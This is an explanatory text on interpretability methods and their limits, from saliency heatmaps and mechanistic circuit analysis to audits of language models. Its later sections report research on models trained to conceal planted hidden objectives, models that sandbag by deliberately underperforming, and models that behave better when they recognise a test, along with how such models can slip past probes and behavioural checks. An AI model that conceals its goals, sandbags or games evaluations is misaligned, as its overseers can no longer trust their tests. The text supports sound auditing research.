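The two sides in medicine disagree less about using explanations to find a model's faults than about using them to certify that it is sound. A wrong explanation does little harm in a search for faults because a test can correct it. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs, and their heatmaps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, and the classifier classified the picture as a horse. That result would have been convincing even if the heatmap method had been unreliable.

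The same approach deals with the false alarms in the 2022 study by Adebayo's team, where the maps often highlighted the hospital tag whether or not the network relied on it. A suspicious inspector could paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how often the prediction changed, which is how the team had sorted the networks. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected signal. If none of the images an inspector examines has a tag, the maps can't highlight one.

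A clean heatmap, like a pass in a sense check, is weak evidence that a model is sound, because many faulty models get one too. Suppose that heatmaps look suspicious for 30 of every 100 faulty networks and 20 of every 100 sound ones. Given 100 of each, a hospital that follows up every suspicious heatmap with a reliable test will find 30 faults that it might otherwise have missed and run 20 unnecessary tests. But a clean heatmap only slightly raises the probability that a network is sound. If 70 per cent of all networks are sound, 73 per cent of those with clean heatmaps are sound.

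Even this small gain depends on the hospital choosing the method and the images itself. Haufe and colleagues note that different methods often give inconsistent explanations of the same prediction, and that a provider can exploit this by presenting whichever explanation looks best.

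## Studying the internal workings of neural networks

Heatmaps and SHAP scores relate a network's output to its inputs but don't show the steps in between. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what computations a network's internal parts perform, and to confirm their explanations by changing those parts and observing the effects. If they fully succeeded, an engineer could follow a neural network as a programmer follows code, but they have come close to this only for very small networks.

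### From a suspected feature to a tested claim

When a network processes a case, each of its units produces a number called its activation. Researchers look for patterns of activations that stand for something recognisable, such as old age or kidney disease, and call these patterns internal features. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out one step of the calculation.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a hospital's neural network has learned to recognise dialysis patients, although nobody gave it that information. She can train a linear model, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations whether a patient is on dialysis. If the probe is accurate on new patients, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

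To find out, she has to make a prediction and test it by intervening on the network. If the network lowers the predicted risk of patients it recognises as on dialysis, then replacing the relevant part of the activations with its average value should raise their predicted risk and hardly affect anyone else's. Suppose it rises by 6 percentage points for dialysis patients and 0.2 for others. As a control, she replaces randomly chosen parts of the activations, and the predicted risk changes by about 0.3 points in both groups. These results support her claim, which would have failed the test if the first replacement had barely changed the predicted risk of dialysis patients.

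Researchers call such a removal an ablation. An ablation can put the network into a state that no real patient's data would produce, so researchers often replace the activations with those from another real case rather than with an average.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known small example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. A clock does the same with 12, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

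They claim that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
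3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up the scores for several frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The right answer gets the maximum score of 1 at every frequency. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn of 113. This network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, compared with 1.4 for the answer that is 8 too high.

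Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They fitted the formula in step 3 to the network's real scores and found that it accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. This showed only that the formula described the scores well, so they tested it with ablations. They measured the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability.

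Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. If the explanation is correct, the last step also needs only ten combinations of activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. An explanation that merely resembled the network's calculation would probably fail at least one of these tests.

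The explanation also helped account for a sudden improvement in the network's performance. The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly but did badly on other pairs until about its 10,000th pass through the training data, when it abruptly began to get nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular method had formed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while the test results hardly changed. Examining the network's internal workings therefore revealed progress that testing did not. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to track only from the finished network, and they concede that they cannot predict when such a jump will come.

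A computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments, so nobody needs this explanation to trust the network. The example is useful mainly because the task is simple enough for researchers to judge the explanation. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the explanation described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

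They filled the gap for a similar network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Each unit in the layer acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles gives the required cosine. They used this account to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input. The limit was between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the real error was between 3 and 5 per cent. The account therefore guaranteed some accuracy, but much less than testing had already shown.

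Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. A network can also look more complicated than it is. Researchers studied networks that multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division. They couldn't describe the computation with a few frequencies, so they suspected a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used mathematics suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents, as a table of logarithms does. When dividing by 7, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 3⁵. Ordering the numbers by these exponents revealed a simple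 circular pattern.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about it with less effort than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

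The networks give larger numbers more weight, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 31 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 30.

A proof in this setting is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The simplest one runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one checks only certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each. Because the network's output is a weighted mixture, if it is right on these, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences that combine them. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

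| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use it with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

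Testing on random sequences is a strong alternative to proof as a way to gain confidence in a network. By Hoeffding's formula, 10,000 sequences would be enough to estimate any of these networks' accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. A proof offers certainty, and it can establish that the network is right on a particular sequence that nobody has run. But it requires an exact definition of the possible inputs and the right answers. A hospital can't write down a formula for which of next year's patients will die, so it could prove statements about its network's calculation but not about the network's accuracy on those patients.

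The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and the explanation of each is off by 1 unit, either too high or too low. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, and in a deep network later layers may magnify the errors. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one-layer networks. When they simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

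Two years later, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes this kind of proof as confined to small models. One response is to build networks that are easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents networks designed so that a program can either confirm a narrow claim about a circuit or return a counterexample. One such claim is that an irrelevant change to the input never alters the circuit's decision. This would help a hospital rule out a particular fault, even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

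### Finding internal features in language models

A single unit in a large language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the model unit by unit gets nowhere. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

activations ≈ constant + Σ (strength of internal feature i) × (direction of internal feature i)

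A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a network's activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature by examining the texts in which it is active. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the feature influenced what the model wrote about, though it doesn't show that the label captured everything the feature does.

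### Searching for planted objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave it 52 false beliefs about how reward models score answers, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained it to conceal these biases.

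Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This counts somewhat against Shen's view that being able to run a model at will is enough to evaluate it, at least for evaluators with three days and no idea what to look for.

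The result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may appear. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing what they were looking for. An auditor who can read the training data may not need to understand the network. Only one team was in the restricted group, so its failure may have been due to chance or to the team's skill.

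*AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to 56 language models with planted behaviours, which an AI agent investigates using different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only ran the model, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not improve the agent's results. The user of a tool must also be able to tell when to believe it, as the experiments with data scientists and SHAP plots suggested for people.

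*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports better results for internal features. Its researchers planted three odd objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, in models from two families. They then ranked the internal features by how much their behavior differed between conversations that showed the objective and ordinary ones. In all six paired runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. However, the researchers already had conversations in which the model pursued the objective, whereas an auditor who suspects nothing would have to find them first.

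A harder audit, in which the people who trained the models tried to mislead the auditors, went badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this audit, which the UK AI Security Institute ran as a game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, of which two sometimes underperformed on purpose and three were honest but had distracting habits. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

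Probes for deception were more useful than reading transcripts. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging but behaved unusually, and the auditors found it hard to tell when to trust the probes. The most effective method was to train a model briefly on a correct answer to one of the test questions. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model and didn't require understanding the models' internals, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Because the game had only one team of auditors and few models, it can't show how often any method would succeed.

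All of these studies used behaviours that researchers had planted through brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. It judges a tool by whether it helps someone predict how the model's answer would change under new conditions. This standard is sensible because it can also be applied to natural behaviours.

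### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Studying a model's internals may be most useful where tests are least reliable, such as when a language model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers have begun to investigate this in their system cards, the reports on tests and risks that they publish with new models. An early example is Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The model often remarked during tests that it seemed to be in one. Anthropic's researchers found internal features that responded to artificial or suspicious situations, and some had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and ran the tests again, it misbehaved more often in some cases.

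The model in the earlier example recognised most of its tests, and its measured rate of misbehaviour was 2.3 per cent, although its rate in use was 5 per cent. If researchers could suppress this recognition completely and change nothing else, they would measure 5 per cent.

In practice, researchers can't be sure of doing either. Suppose the rate rises from 2.3 to 4 per cent after the intervention. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or the intervention may have made it behave erratically. Researchers can check by suppressing random internal features equally strongly. If the rate then stays near 2.3 per cent, the rise is more likely to have come from the model recognising fewer tests. The rate in use could still be above 4 per cent, because the model may still have recognised some tests in a way the researchers hadn't found.

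### Doubts about what the methods find

A network's behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. By the usual standards, many different circuits in the same network explained its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several incompatible interpretations.

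A made-up network shows how this can happen. Let a and b be 1 if a patient has a certain symptom and 0 if not, and suppose the network must report whether exactly one symptom is present. One part of it computes

a + b − 2 × (the amount by which a + b exceeds 1)

and another part computes the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign. Both give the right answer for every patient, and the network returns their average. Two researchers could each publish a different part as "the" circuit, and each could show that it does the job alone. The choice matters once the inputs change. If the hospital starts to record mild symptoms as 0.5, a patient with two mild symptoms gets 1 from one part and 0 from the other.

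The researchers could discover the disagreement by testing both circuits on such a patient. Others have tried to make the search for circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for proving that a circuit will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the data used to find it. The paper also warns that people may mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model. A method can return the same circuit every time and still miss others that work equally well.

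Interpretability methods can also find structure that means nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately left out the usual correction for making thousands of comparisons. A later paper by Méloux and colleagues, named after the salmon, warned that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Thomas Heap and colleagues had reported in 2025 that when they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the resulting internal features scored about as high on an automatic rating of interpretability as those from trained models.

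The remedy, which Adebayo's team used for saliency maps, is to run the method on a randomised network too and believe only findings that go beyond what it produces there. Interventions also help. A random network cannot do addition, so none of its internal features could pass the ablation tests that Nanda and colleagues applied.

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with simpler methods on 113 classification datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests better than probes built on a sparse autoencoder did, and decided to give autoencoders a lower priority. However, training a probe requires labelled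 examples of what it should detect. An autoencoder may help researchers find something that nobody had thought to label, and they can then build a probe for it.

The labels may also depend on the wording of a text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, listed the 20 strongest internal features for a sentence, changed the wording and listed them again. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the original 20 on the list, averaged over the model's layers, and rewriting the sentence could leave about 5. For the newer Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were about 18 and 14. An auditor who used these lists to block or allow requests could reach different decisions about sentences with nearly the same meaning.

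The autoencoder may not be the cause, since a dictionary synonym may not fit the sentence and the language model may itself react to the change. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements. They also retrained an autoencoder for one of GPT-2's layers to follow the model more closely. This lowered their upper bound on the error by about 90 per cent, but there were still only 2 or 3 of the 20 internal features that they could guarantee would survive a change of wording. Their verification method works on one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a whole model.

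Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition and now leads DeepMind's interpretability team. In a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't rule out deception in the unexplained part. He expects better tools to reduce this problem but not remove it. He doesn't think testing behaviour is reliable either, because a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever its input looked like a test. He therefore recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

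An extra layer helps less if it misses the same models as the others. Suppose behavioural tests detect half of all deceptive models and a probe detects 60 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of deceptive models escape both. If the tests also miss every model that the probe misses, 40 per cent escape both. There is some reason to hope for independence, since a model that imitates honest answers need not have honest-looking activations. But the sandbagging game showed that people can train a model to evade both kinds of check.

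### Standards for interpretations

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying a model's internals should count as evaluating it only if the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if an intervention could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when the data or the training run changes, and predictive if it correctly states what the model will do in untested conditions.

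Translation shows how a unit in a neural network can have two interpretations that both fit all the training texts. A translator working from English into Spanish has to give "the doctor" a gender even if the English text doesn't. Suppose that all the doctors in the training texts are men and all the men are doctors, and that a certain unit is active whenever the model uses the masculine form. The unit may stand for "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from occupation, or it may stand for "male". A sentence about a female doctor distinguishes the two interpretations, because only a unit that stands for "doctor" should respond to it.

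Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method by their three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks that predict through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of which words a model attends to | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, not an experiment, and individual studies can do better than their method's rating. For example, the explanation of modular addition led to predictions that ablations could have refuted, and Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in networks with other sizes and remainders.

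Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a ladder of five tiers, which they call TRUST:

1. The model predicts well, the interpretation matches what the model computes, and it is relevant to the people who will use it.
2. Independent experts can review it with a realistic amount of work, preferably without knowing which results are real and which are controls.
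3. It stays the same under small changes to the data and means the same thing to everyone involved.
4. It works on dozens of datasets and in artificial settings where researchers know the right answer.
5. It leads to a new prediction or action, and an experiment then confirms it.

One of the graded methods finds the internal circuit that a language model uses to score prostate cancer from pathologists' reports. Urologists recognised the highlighted words as medically relevant, but it was unclear whether they could connect the circuit itself with clinical reasoning. The method partly meets the first four tiers but not the fifth.

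The paper's example of success is the iterative random forest, which combines decision trees and reports the combinations of features that appear consistently. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations that it suggested. This is impressive, but with only five results the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The method also isn't a neural network. Yu helped to develop all four methods that the paper grades, and the framework grew out of work on the iterative random forest, so that method's high marks are unsurprising.

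The fifth tier is still the most valuable part of the proposal, because it is the hardest to pass with a merely plausible explanation. Sanchez and Yu give an example from brain research. Scientists used a model of brain activity to predict which topics excite a particular region, had a language model write stories about those topics, and measured whether the region responded. The measurements could have contradicted the predictions, which did worse for some regions than for others.

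An interpretation therefore needs its own validation before anyone uses it as grounds for trusting a model. A developer's report that a probe found no deception in a new language model means little unless it also includes how often the probe detects deception that is present and how often it wrongly flags honest models. If the probe detected 45 out of 50 planted deceptions, its true detection rate for deceptions of that kind is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. But deception that arose naturally may look different inside the network, just as patients at another hospital may differ from those in the test data, and nobody has a large collection of naturally deceptive models to test on. The developer can at least plant deceptions in several different ways, train the probe on some of them and check whether it detects the rest.
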